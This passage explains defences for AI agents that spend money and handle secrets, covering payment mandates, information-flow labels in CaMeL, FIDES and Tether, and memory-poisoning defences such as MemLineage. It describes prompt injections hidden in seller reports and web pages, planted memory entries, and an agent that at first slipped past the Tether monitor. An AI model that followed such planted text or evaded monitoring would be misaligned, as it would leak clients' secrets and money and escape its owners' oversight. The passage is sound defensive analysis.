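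The budget rule has no equivalent of `reserved`. To prevent several purchases under one mandate, the specification tells the agent not to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the company checking the mandate should make its own reservations. The specification also doesn't cover delegation from one agent to another, so the consultancy's two sub-agents would need some other arrangement.

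A signed limit also cannot cap total spending unless someone keeps a running total. Farigate, whose software checks AP2 mandates, states in its documentation that the software records budget and reuse limits but does not yet enforce them across payments. Three purchases of 40 credits each could therefore all pass under a limit of 100.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe put the limit in the payment credential. Under their Agentic Commerce Protocol, published in September 2025, the seller receives a token instead of the card number. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. If the consultancy used such tokens, its ledger could reserve the maximum amount for each one and release any uncharged amount when the token expired. Without the ledger, charges could stay within each token's maximum but together exceed the budget.

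In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of AP2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is developing it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, includes mandates as an option, which is active only if the merchant and the agent's platform both declare support.

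No single system has become the standard. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the chip-card standards body, is developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one standard to win, because probably none will. For now, an owner who relies on a signed limit has to find out which company, if any, enforces it for each payment.

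### Losses within the limit

With a working cap of 100 credits, the consultancy can lose at most 100 credits on the task. If it runs twenty tasks a day, each with its own 100-credit cap, it can lose up to 2,000 a day, so it probably wants an overall cap as well.

An agent with a spending cap can still waste everything it is allowed to spend. If a hidden instruction gets it to spend 35 of its 100 credits on a worthless report, the remaining 65 won't cover both of the other reports. In that case, the cap makes a small fraud more harmful to the client's project.

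Simulated financial markets also show that agents can stay solvent and still spend badly. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave simulated traders run by language models 100 units of cash and four shares each. The traders could not borrow, but the markets still produced price bubbles. The consultancy can rule out some bad purchases by adding a list of approved sellers and a maximum price per report. A person or model still has to decide whether a particular report is worth 35 credits.

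## Rules in code: what may leave

Secrets are harder to protect than a budget because a message contains no figure for how much it reveals. Suppose the client, Norvik Foods, says in its brief that it plans to sell chilled meals in Portugal. The research agent could leak the plan by emailing the brief to a seller. A web search for "Norvik Foods Portugal" would also leak it, and a search for "chilled meals Lisbon" might too if the search company knows who the consultancy's clients are.

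### Noninterference

The strictest definition of secrecy is noninterference, which goes back to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. A system satisfies it if the outputs that an outsider sees do not change when the secret changes. If $O(p, s)$ stands for everything the outsider sees when the agent works with public information $p$ and secret $s$, the condition is

$$O(p, s_1) = O(p, s_2) \quad \text{for every } p,\ s_1 \text{ and } s_2$$

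A language model picks its words partly at random, so for an agent the two sides must have the same probabilities, though the exact words may differ from run to run.

The condition compares two runs, but a monitor only ever sees one. Suppose it sees the agent read a brief about Portugal and then search for "food retail Portugal". Two quite different agents could have done this:

| Agent | Search when the brief names Portugal | Search when the brief names Spain |
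|---|---|---|
| Always searches for Portugal | food retail Portugal | food retail Portugal |
| Copies the country from the brief | food retail Portugal | food retail Spain |

An agent that copies the country from the brief into its search reveals where the client is going, but an agent that always searches for Portugal reveals nothing about the brief. When the brief names Portugal, the two agents' runs look the same from outside, so the monitor must either allow both searches or refuse both. Stopping the leak therefore means refusing the harmless search too. Sistla and colleagues accept the same limit for Tether, their monitor for shell commands. They say it cannot precisely guarantee noninterference because it follows a single run.

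A good design minimizes such refusals of harmless work, for example by recording each search term along with its source.

### Word filters and recipient lists

The simplest check searches each outgoing message for the secret's exact words. A filter for "Norvik Foods" would stop a search that contains the name, but it would pass "the Norwegian chilled-meals company", a translation, or the name spelled backwards. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a similar weakness in filters that look for known prompt injections. It cites tests in which such filters stopped fewer than 30% of new attacks, because attackers switch to paraphrases, encodings or unusual characters. Word filters are still a simple way to catch accidental leaks of fixed strings such as passwords and card numbers.

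A recipient allow-list checks where a message is going, regardless of what it says. If the wrapper sends email only to the consultancy's staff and to Norvik, it won't email the brief to anyone else, however the brief is worded. But the list has to match addresses exactly. A rule that accepts any address ending in "norvik.com" also accepts addresses at "notnorvik.com", a domain anyone could register.

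Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much such details matter by running 33 working variants of their attacks against four monitors. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the tools' arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. A monitor that also tied permissions to the user's task and restricted where confidential data could go let through 1.

A recipient list does little to limit what the research agent discloses, however, because the agent must contact a search engine and a seller of reports to do its job. Once they are on the list, the agent can send them anything.

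### Withholding what the task doesn't need

If the wrapper keeps the brief out of the agent's context, and the agent has no tool that can fetch it, the agent can't reveal it. Changing the brief then can't change what the agent sends, so this simple measure achieves noninterference for the data it withholds.

AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues presented in 2024, applied the idea to assistants that talk to outsiders on a user's behalf. One model receives the user's data and the task, and selects the items the task needs. A second model talks to the outsider and receives only those items. The outsider might invent an emergency to justify disclosing a medical record that the task doesn't need, but the second model doesn't have the record, and the outsider's story doesn't reach the first model.

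The consultancy could likewise use a separate agent to deal with the seller, and give it a topic and a budget but not the brief. A model still selects what that agent receives, and AirGapAgent's separation does not protect the items the model selects. If the topic is "chilled meals in Portugal", the purchasing agent has the most sensitive part of the brief.

### A model that plans and a model that reads

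Withholding data also doesn't help when the agent has to read text that an attacker may have written. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the work between two models. A planner takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but it does not see untrusted text. A reader with no access to tools processes that text. Software around the two models stores the reader's output in variables, which the planner refers to by name without seeing their contents.

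If a seller hides a request for the client's brief in a sample report, the reader may follow it, but the reader can't send email, and the planner never sees the request. The attacker can still corrupt the reader's answer. If the planner has asked for the seller's contact address and intends to write to it, the hidden text can supply the attacker's address instead, and the planner will then send the message there.

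The separation also doesn't prevent mistakes by the planner. A planner that has the client's name may put it in a search query even without an attack. To catch corrupted answers and careless queries, the wrapper needs a record of where each value came from and who may receive it. It can keep this record in a label that stays with the data and passes to anything derived from it.

### CaMeL: labels on a plan written in advance

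CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, combines labels with the separation of planner and reader. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works before proposing an extension. The planner sees the user's request, which CaMeL assumes is trustworthy, and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python. A plan to message a colleague might look like this:

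```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = reader("find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(to=address, text="Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line and attaches two tags to every value. "Sources" records where the value came from, and "readers" records who may see it. The channel's messages come from an untrusted source, and `address` inherits that tag because the reader extracted it from those messages. The text "Meeting at 3pm" comes from the planner's own code, so it counts as trusted.

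When the plan reaches a tool call, the interpreter checks it against a policy, here a short Python function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the policy for `send_message` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the call, because anyone who can post in the channel could have planted the address.

The protection depends on which arguments the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) includes a similar plan whose policy checks the subject and body of an email but not the recipient. The call therefore passes even though the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and is labelled correctly. In that run the address happened to be correct.

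CaMeL needs some form of declassification, which means deliberately releasing data that its label would otherwise block. CaMeL's policies are ordinary functions, so the consultancy can write exceptions into them. For example, a policy could allow an approved seller to receive the budget figure from the brief, but nothing else in it.

The planner writes the plan before any tool runs, so text that the agent reads later can't add a step, even one the user would want. If the request is "do whatever the client's latest email asks", the planner can't know the steps in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a difference from FIDES, which lets the planner read a result, though with a drawback.

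A complete plan can also be checked against the rules before anything runs. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues translates the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and checks it with a model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. In the example, the checker can detect from the code alone that the recipient comes from the reader. It returns the offending path, and the planner can then try to repair the plan, perhaps by taking Bob's address from a trusted directory. Because the checker simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

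### FIDES: labels on each step

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft on the ordinary agent loop. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time and can react to results. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result counts as trusted only if every input was trusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every input:

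$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

For example, the consultancy may read both the brief and a loan memo, Norvik may read only the brief, and Norvik's bank may read only the memo, so only the consultancy may read a summary of both.

The wrapper can't determine which parts of the context influenced a model's answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of the whole context. If every tool result went into the context, one untrusted email would make everything after it untrusted. So when a result's label is stricter than the context's, FIDES stores the result in a variable. The planner receives a name such as `#email_1.body`, which it can pass to a tool. The wrapper fills in the contents, with their own label, just before the call.

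Before each tool call, the wrapper can apply two rules:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, goes ahead only if trusted data alone led to the decision and its arguments. A looser version leaves out some arguments, such as the text of a message.
- A message goes out only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents.

The consultancy can require outgoing messages to pass both rules or either one. If either is enough, a decision based only on trusted data can override the list of readers. Costa and colleagues relate this to "robust declassification", reasoning that a release is probably intentional if no attacker could have influenced it. This works when a person asks the agent to forward a private document, but it is risky for the consultancy because a planner that has read only trusted material can still put the client's name in a search by mistake. For web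 searches, the consultancy should always apply the rule about readers.

FIDES also offers a narrower form of declassification. The planner can send the reader a question and restrict the answer to yes, no, or an option from a fixed list. Software enforces the restriction while the reader generates its answer, and the answer's label records the restriction. A policy can then apply looser rules to a one-bit answer than to free text, because one bit can't carry a hidden instruction or reveal much of a secret. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label and the wrapper may block later calls.

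Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It rules out copying secret data into a message but lets the choice of tool calls depend on the secret, so an outsider who watches which tools the agent uses may learn something about it. They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect ban all outward calls once the agent had used a tool that may read secret data.

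### A search for the client's name

Suppose the consultancy runs the research agent on a system like FIDES and requires every search to satisfy the rule about readers. The search tool runs through the consultancy's own wrapper, so the check happens before the query leaves.

1. An analyst asks the agent to find reports on the market described in the brief. The wrapper puts the brief in a variable, with the consultancy and Norvik as its permitted readers.
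2. The planner asks the reader to write a search query from the brief. The reader returns "Norvik Foods chilled meals Portugal", and the wrapper gives the query the brief's label.
3. The planner requests a web search with this query. The search company is not a permitted reader, so the wrapper refuses and tells the planner which rule applied.
4. The planner asks the reader to leave out the client's name. The new query is "chilled meals Portugal". It still comes from the brief and keeps its label, so the wrapper refuses again.
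5. The planner asks the reader to choose the client's sector from a public list of 16. The reader chooses "prepared food". The consultancy's policy allows an answer from this list to go into a search, so the wrapper sends "market reports prepared food".

A word filter would have passed the query in step 4, although it reveals the product and the country. The query in step 5 reveals at most which of 16 sectors the client is in, or four bits of information. The policy should also limit how many such queries the planner may make, since together they can reveal more than any one of them does.

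The allowed query is also less specific, so the agent will have to sort through reports on other products and countries. If the analyst considers "chilled meals Portugal" safe to search for, she can declassify those words by putting them in her request. The planner can then use them freely because they come from her and not from the brief.

### Tests on AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on these designs comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. The agents work in simulated versions of an office suite, a bank, a travel site and Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instruction where outside text normally appears, such as in an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent took actions such as sending an email or moving money, according to *Assessing Automated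 Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller give 67% for CaMeL, which may come from an earlier version of the results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

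FIDES did less well on its tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed when nobody attacked them. All three agents used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
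| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged across the four settings, the ordinary agent scored 84% without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES scored 50%. Variables recovered only 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. When Costa and colleagues switched to o1, a stronger reasoning model that made fewer mistakes with variables, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

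The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks. In the banking tests, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The right steps depend on what the agent reads in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An attacker who can write to the file could redirect the payment, and the labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged.

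Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, neither agent carried out an attack that broke the policy. The setup partly explains this result, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Real owners have to label their data without knowing where the attacks will come from. The policy also permitted some manipulation, such as hidden text that changed a summary without changing the agent's actions.

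The experiment tested protection against injected instructions much more than protection of secrets. FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, and the tested version left out the restricted answers used for declassification. The search in the example above needs both variables for confidential data and restricted answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an agent would handle that search.

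Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these overstate the drawbacks of label checks by counting a task as lost whenever a check blocks a step, although in practice a person could approve that step. Many undefended agents already ask for approval before every action with consequences, so a fair comparison should count how often each design needs a person's approval. Even basic label checks cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate.

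Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and policies so the planner can avoid steps the wrapper would refuse. It completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. Such tasks should be especially hard for a planner that has to choose its steps in advance.

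### Working out what a shell command does

CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls such as `send_message`, whose arguments specify the recipient and the content. Coding agents mostly use a shell, where one command can run a script that opens any file and contacts any server. The text of the command may reveal little about its effects, and observing them as it runs would be too late to prevent a disclosure.

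Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a server. Meanwhile, a proxy holds any outgoing network traffic. Tether translates the record into a few basic actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

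In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent may read a confidential inventory but may not send it to an outside website. It runs three commands:

1. It uploads a harmless status report to the website. The report has the label "public", so Tether allows the upload.
2. It copies the inventory over the status report. Tether allows the copy and changes the report's label to "sensitive".
3. It repeats the upload command from step 1, character for character. Tether refuses, because the file now has a different label.

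The label also stays with data that passes through temporary files. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, without tracking which bytes went where. This avoids missing a flow but causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. With its default rules, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of the harmful sessions and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy as text, it blocked fewer harmless sessions (3.5%) but also stopped slightly fewer harmful ones.

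These numbers probably overstate how well Tether works. Its scope excludes sessions with background processes or databases, which it can block but not follow in detail, and the researchers refined the policy by testing it on benchmark sessions. They also note that no monitor of this kind can stop an attack that depends on meaning, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit. In a separate test, an agent told to get around Tether at first succeeded in 40% of attempts. After the researchers fixed the gaps it had found, its success rate fell to zero, though they used only ten tasks.

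### When everything ends up secret

Labels tend to get stricter as an agent works, a problem known as label creep. Combining data can remove permitted readers but never add any. Suppose the research agent opens Norvik's brief in its context, and then another client's. Only the consultancy may read what the agent writes next, so the wrapper blocks the agent from sending either client even a meeting time. Any note the agent saves inherits the same label, and so does any later task that reads it. By the end of the week, nearly everything the agent produces may be marked secret, although most of it contains no secrets.

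Tether blocks more harmless sessions because it assumes that an agent uses everything it reads. A coding agent may run `grep -r`, a command that searches every file in a folder for a word. The command opens any confidential files in the folder, and Tether then treats the agent as having read secrets even if the search found nothing in them. Searches like this accounted for 17 of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked.

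Variables slow label creep by keeping restricted data out of the context. Costa and colleagues also point to research on giving answers narrower labels. In this approach, software looks for the parts of the context that influenced an answer and runs the model again with only those parts, so the new answer needs only their labels.

A person can also lift a label. In Prudentia, the agent may ask the user to endorse, or vouch for, an untrusted document. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, a harmless email lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one question instead of needing ten approvals.

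They decided against a similar shortcut for secrets because whether it is right to release private information often depends on the recipient and the occasion. They prefer to have a person approve each message. At the consultancy, an analyst would have to read every search query that draws on the brief. A less laborious precaution is to start each client's work in a fresh context, which removes the other clients' labels as long as the agent doesn't carry over its old notes.

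## Rules in code: what may be kept

A label protects a secret only while software keeps it attached to the data. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports that FIDES drops its labels at the end of each run, so a note an agent saves in one task comes back unlabeled in the next.

Suppose the research agent reads the 35-credit report and decides not to buy it. The wrapper erases the text, but the agent has already saved the report's main finding in its memory store: "Lesson learned: shoppers in Lisbon choose chilled meals by shelf life, not price." The agent has broken the seller's condition without spending or sending anything, so neither the ledger nor the checks on outgoing messages can catch it.

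The wrapper has its best chance to stop such a note when the model asks to save it. It built the model's context, so it has a record of every document the note could have come from. A month later, the note looks like any other entry. Wrappers typically choose entries for a new context by their similarity to the current task, and *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that this ranking doesn't account for whether an entry is trustworthy.

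### Four designs for a memory store

The consultancy could limit the store in four ways:

| Design | What the agent can learn | What an attacker can plant |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | Nothing beyond the inputs to the current call | Nothing that outlasts the call |
| Memory for one session | Anything, until the task ends | Any text, until the task ends |
| Typed fields with fixed permitted values | Facts that fit the fields | A false value, but no instructions |
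| Free text with provenance | Anything | Any text, with its source on record |

If the agent has no lasting memory, as in the Information Bazaar, the wrapper discards whatever the model wrote unless a later step needs it. The agent can't retain what it learned because it has nowhere to write it, but it also can't remember which sellers wasted its money last week.

With session memory, the agent has a folder for the length of a task, and the wrapper deletes it afterwards, so the lesson never reaches another client's project. But the agent can still use the lesson in its answer to Norvik, which the seller didn't agree to. If a task runs for days, a planted note also has days to take effect.

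Typed fields turn lessons into entries on a form. After each inspection, the consultancy could let the agent record a sector and a rating:

```
save(sector, rating):
    if sector is not in the list of 16 sectors: refuse
    if rating is not 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5: refuse
    seller = the seller in the wrapper's own log
    bought = yes or no, from the ledger
    store (seller, bought, sector, rating)
```

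The finding about shelf life doesn't fit this form. The model chooses one of 80 combinations, or about six bits, and the wrapper fills in the rest. Hidden text in a report might get the agent to give a bad seller five out of five, but it can't plant an instruction or a bank account number in the record. A hundred records together carry about 630 bits, as much as 80 characters of text, although the agent would need a code to write and read a message that way. Even a single rating keeps some information from an unbought report, so the consultancy and the seller have to agree on whether that counts as keeping the report.

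When notes are free text with provenance, the agent may save any sentence, and the wrapper attaches a list of the documents that were in the context at the time. If the list includes an unbought report, the wrapper can refuse the note. But the agent may well write the note before it decides what to buy, in which case the wrapper can hold the note as pending, much as the ledger reserves money for a payment in progress. The wrapper stores the note if the agent buys every report on the list and deletes it otherwise. If the agent buys only two of three listed reports, the wrapper deletes the note even if most of it comes from those two, and the agent has to write it again from them. The wrapper has to treat summaries from compaction the same way.

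The looser designs exist because memory is useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that saving and retrieving memories more aggressively helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting an entry in the store to mislead the agent later. In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent acts on the attacker's text soon after reading it, but a poisoned entry can take effect weeks later, when the original page or email is gone.

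An attacker can plant an entry in an agent's memory without direct access to the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one attack that uses only ordinary queries, and concludes that an attacker can exploit anything that influences what the agent stores. Attackers can plant procedures as well as false facts, because some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, and an attacker who influences the task can get a malicious one saved.

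Microsoft (2026) documented companies using the technique for advertising. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that passed through email traffic. The links sat behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts promoted sites that give health or financial advice, where a biased recommendation could harm people.

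Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reproduced four published attacks on agents that used eight different models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 38.2% of the time. In another test, the attack still worked in 51% to 61% of cases, even when up to eight sessions passed between planting the poisoned memory and trying to exploit it.

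The study's own defence records each entry's origin when the entry is written and doesn't let it change afterwards. An entry from an untrusted source can't authorise a consequential action unless a separate step has raised its authority. The defence blocked all 1,152 attacks, and the agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks with or without it. When the researchers removed the fixed origins, the attacks worked again.

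Attack success rates in this field depend heavily on what researchers count as a success. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave 29 models planted records that called for deleting files. The same 14,294 trials yield a rate of 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletion requests are counted. The lowest figure uses the rule Leong set before collecting the data.

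The consultancy could also try to screen each note's text before saving it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested such defences at three levels of difficulty. They did fairly well against direct corruption of the memory but failed much more often at the two harder levels. They have the same weakness as word filters, since a harmful note can look just like a useful one.

### What a signature proves

The wrapper can check who wrote a record instead of judging its text. In Leong's design, every legitimate writer computes a tag from the record's content and a secret key. Before a record enters the context, software outside the model recomputes the tag and drops the record if the result doesn't match the original tag. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag, and changing the content makes the old tag invalid.

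A second check covers actions. To delete files, the agent needs a token that permits deletion in one folder. The software issues the token and never shows it to the model. When the model requests a deletion, the software checks whether the requested location is in the token's folder.

Leong tested both checks in 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of these, the record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the software rejected all 750 records before calling the model. These trials show that the code works as written, but not how well it would withstand an attacker who looks for bugs.

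In the remaining 600 trials, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the software stopped every attempt. In 34 of those attempts, the path went through a link inside the folder that pointed outside it. A simpler check that reads only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

The design was weak in 42 of the trials, where a legitimate tool had signed a record containing an attacker's request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The signature was valid and the location was allowed, and the models deleted files in 31 of the 42. The true figure is probably higher, because a cap on output length cut off some of Claude's answers. With a higher cap, the count was 36.

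A signature can't prevent this because it only shows who vouched for a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose the consultancy's web tool signs every page it fetches. Its signature on a seller's page is valid, since the tool did fetch that page, but the words are still the seller's. Whether the agent should act on them depends on what the consultancy wants, which the signature doesn't show. In Leong's design, the same shared key creates and checks the tags, so anyone who can check a record can also sign one, and the signature doesn't even identify a single writer.

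The software also rejects records that are more than five minutes old or that it has already accepted. These limits suit messages, but an agent may reread its notes for months. For a lasting store, the wrapper would have to apply the limits only when a record arrives, then check just the signature each time the agent rereads it. Signing memory records also gives no protection if the same text reaches the model as a tool result. Leong also found and fixed a bug that let a record dated ten minutes in the future pass the age limit because its age came out negative.

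### Notes that inherit the trust of their sources

The "lesson learned" would pass a signature check too, because the agent wrote it and signed it with its own key. MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, therefore stores a list of sources with each signed entry. The sources, which they call parents, are the items that were in the context when the agent wrote the entry. Each entry also has a trust level from 0 to 3, where 0 means trusted and 3 means that the text came from outside, for example from a web page. A new entry $c$ takes its level from its parents $p$:

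$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p\,:\,w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p)$$

The weight $w(p,c)$, between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly the parent influenced the new entry, and $\tau$ is a threshold the owner sets. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, as with FIDES's labels, but here only if its weight exceeds $\tau$. Later entries inherit the level in the same way.

Suppose a seller's web page contains a false account number for payments:

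1. The agent reads the page, which has level 3, and saves a summary that includes the account number. MemLineage records the page as a parent and gives the summary level 3.
2. A month later, the agent retrieves the summary while paying an invoice and requests a payment to that account.
3. A gate in front of the payment tool traces the account number to a level-3 entry and refuses the payment. If the consultancy keeps a trusted list of sellers' accounts, the gate can instead insert the correct number and let the payment go ahead.

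The gate applies only to sensitive actions, such as making payments, sending emails and running code. The agent may still use the summary to answer a question about the seller's catalogue.

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone and with no defence, using three kinds of attack:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry planted under the agent's own name | Outside text that the agent summarised |
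|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack worked | Attack worked | Attack worked |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack worked | Attack worked |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent was scripted to always do what the planted text asked, so the table shows what each mechanism can stop, not how often attacks succeed in practice. The researchers also ran a small test with real models, in which an agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, no forbidden call went through for either model, but with so few trials the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex could still be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never attempted the call, so its results don't show whether the defence works.

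On six banking tests from AgentDojo, Ouyang and Hou used an agent designed to trust tool results. The attack worked in all six tests without a defence and with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed only two of the user's six tasks when the gate just refused payments, the same number as without a defence, and four when the gate could substitute trusted values.

Checking the source of each argument also avoids some label creep. A rule that blocked any action with untrusted text in the context would have stopped all 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. MemLineage's per-argument rule allowed nine of them and still kept out every value the attacker supplied. The software adds less than a millisecond to each write or retrieval, which is negligible compared with a model call.

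MemLineage can lose track of a source. If nobody records an entry's parent, or no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted. The weights are especially fragile when a model estimates them. In one of the researchers' scenarios, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each new summary, so at the fifth it is

$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.216$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the entry loses its untrusted level at that point, and a patient attacker gets through. The owner can avoid this by giving every item in the context a weight of 1, but this causes more false alarms. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without a recorded parent. It would also block a payment or an email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember, unless the user confirmed it again.

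A list of sources also helps only if the gate uses it well. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, one defence tracked lineage but raised an alarm only when a value conflicted with a registered one. An attack that sent data to a new address conflicted with nothing in the registry, so it succeeded 78.5% of the time, the same rate as without a defence.

MemLineage's standard gate would stop the "lesson learned" from authorising a payment but let the agent use the lesson in its answer to Norvik, which is what the seller of the 35-credit report wants to prevent. The consultancy would have to add a rule against storing any entry with an unbought report among its parents. The list of parents makes that rule easy to write and would also help the consultancy find entries that need erasing later.

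### Who controls memory in current products

Anthropic's memory tool gives the developer the most control, because the developer's code carries out every read and write. That code could implement any of the four designs, for example by emptying the folder after each task or by refusing anything that doesn't fit a form.

The default behaviour is much looser. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's system automatically instructs Claude to look at its memory folder before doing anything else, and to record its progress and thoughts as it works. The tool therefore encourages notes like the "lesson learned", and a planted file has a good chance of entering the context at the start of every task. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude "usually refuses" to save sensitive information, and developers who want stronger guarantees should strip such data in their own code. Anthropic also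 advises them to limit file sizes, delete files that have long gone unused, and resolve each path to its true location before checking that it lies inside the folder. That last check stopped the 34 link-based deletions in Leong's test.

Anthropic also hosts agents and their memory on its own servers. An agent loses what it learned when a session ends unless the developer attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists "read and write" as the default access, but the developer can choose "read only", and the file system then rejects any write by the agent. The consultancy could keep analyst-approved lessons in a read-only store and give the agent a separate store for its own notes. An agent misled by a seller's report could then fill its own store with nonsense but couldn't alter the approved lessons.

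Access applies to a whole store, so a note based on a rejected report is as accessible as one based on a bought report. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session produced each memory. This is closer to a signature than to MemLineage's list of sources. A developer would probably have to search the session's record to find out which web page led to a note.

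In consumer products, the company sets the rules and the user can adjust some of them. Memory is on by default in Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Claude saves sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user allows it, and then shows a notice each time it does so. Users can't permit it to save certain other information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic doesn't explain whether separate code enforces these exclusions or the model applies them itself. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can view their saved memories, delete individual ones or switch the feature off. These controls help against memory poisoning only if users check what has been saved, and Microsoft warns that people may not realise anyone has tampered with their assistant.

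When colleagues share an assistant, the rules must also specify which notes it can use with which people. One of Anthropic's workplace products keeps separate notes for each channel and each one-to-one conversation, plus a set for the whole workspace. Claude can add to the workspace notes when working in any public channel, and it reads them in every channel, including private ones. Notes from a private conversation therefore stay out of other people's channels, but a false "convention" that someone plants in a public channel could reach every private one.

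## Relying on the judgement of models and human reviewers

Fixed code can enforce rules about things it can read, such as a price, an address or a list of sources. But whether an agent should pass on a fact often depends on why the recipient wants it, which is harder to record in a data field. For example, an agent should normally share a patient's back injury with her doctor but not her employer. If she asks her employer for a different desk, though, the employer needs to know about the injury too. A label listing permitted readers can't distinguish these cases, because the employer is either on the list or not.

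### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum set out this view of privacy in 2004 and called it contextual integrity. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it as the idea that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on social role, purpose and norms rather than on a simple division into public and private facts.

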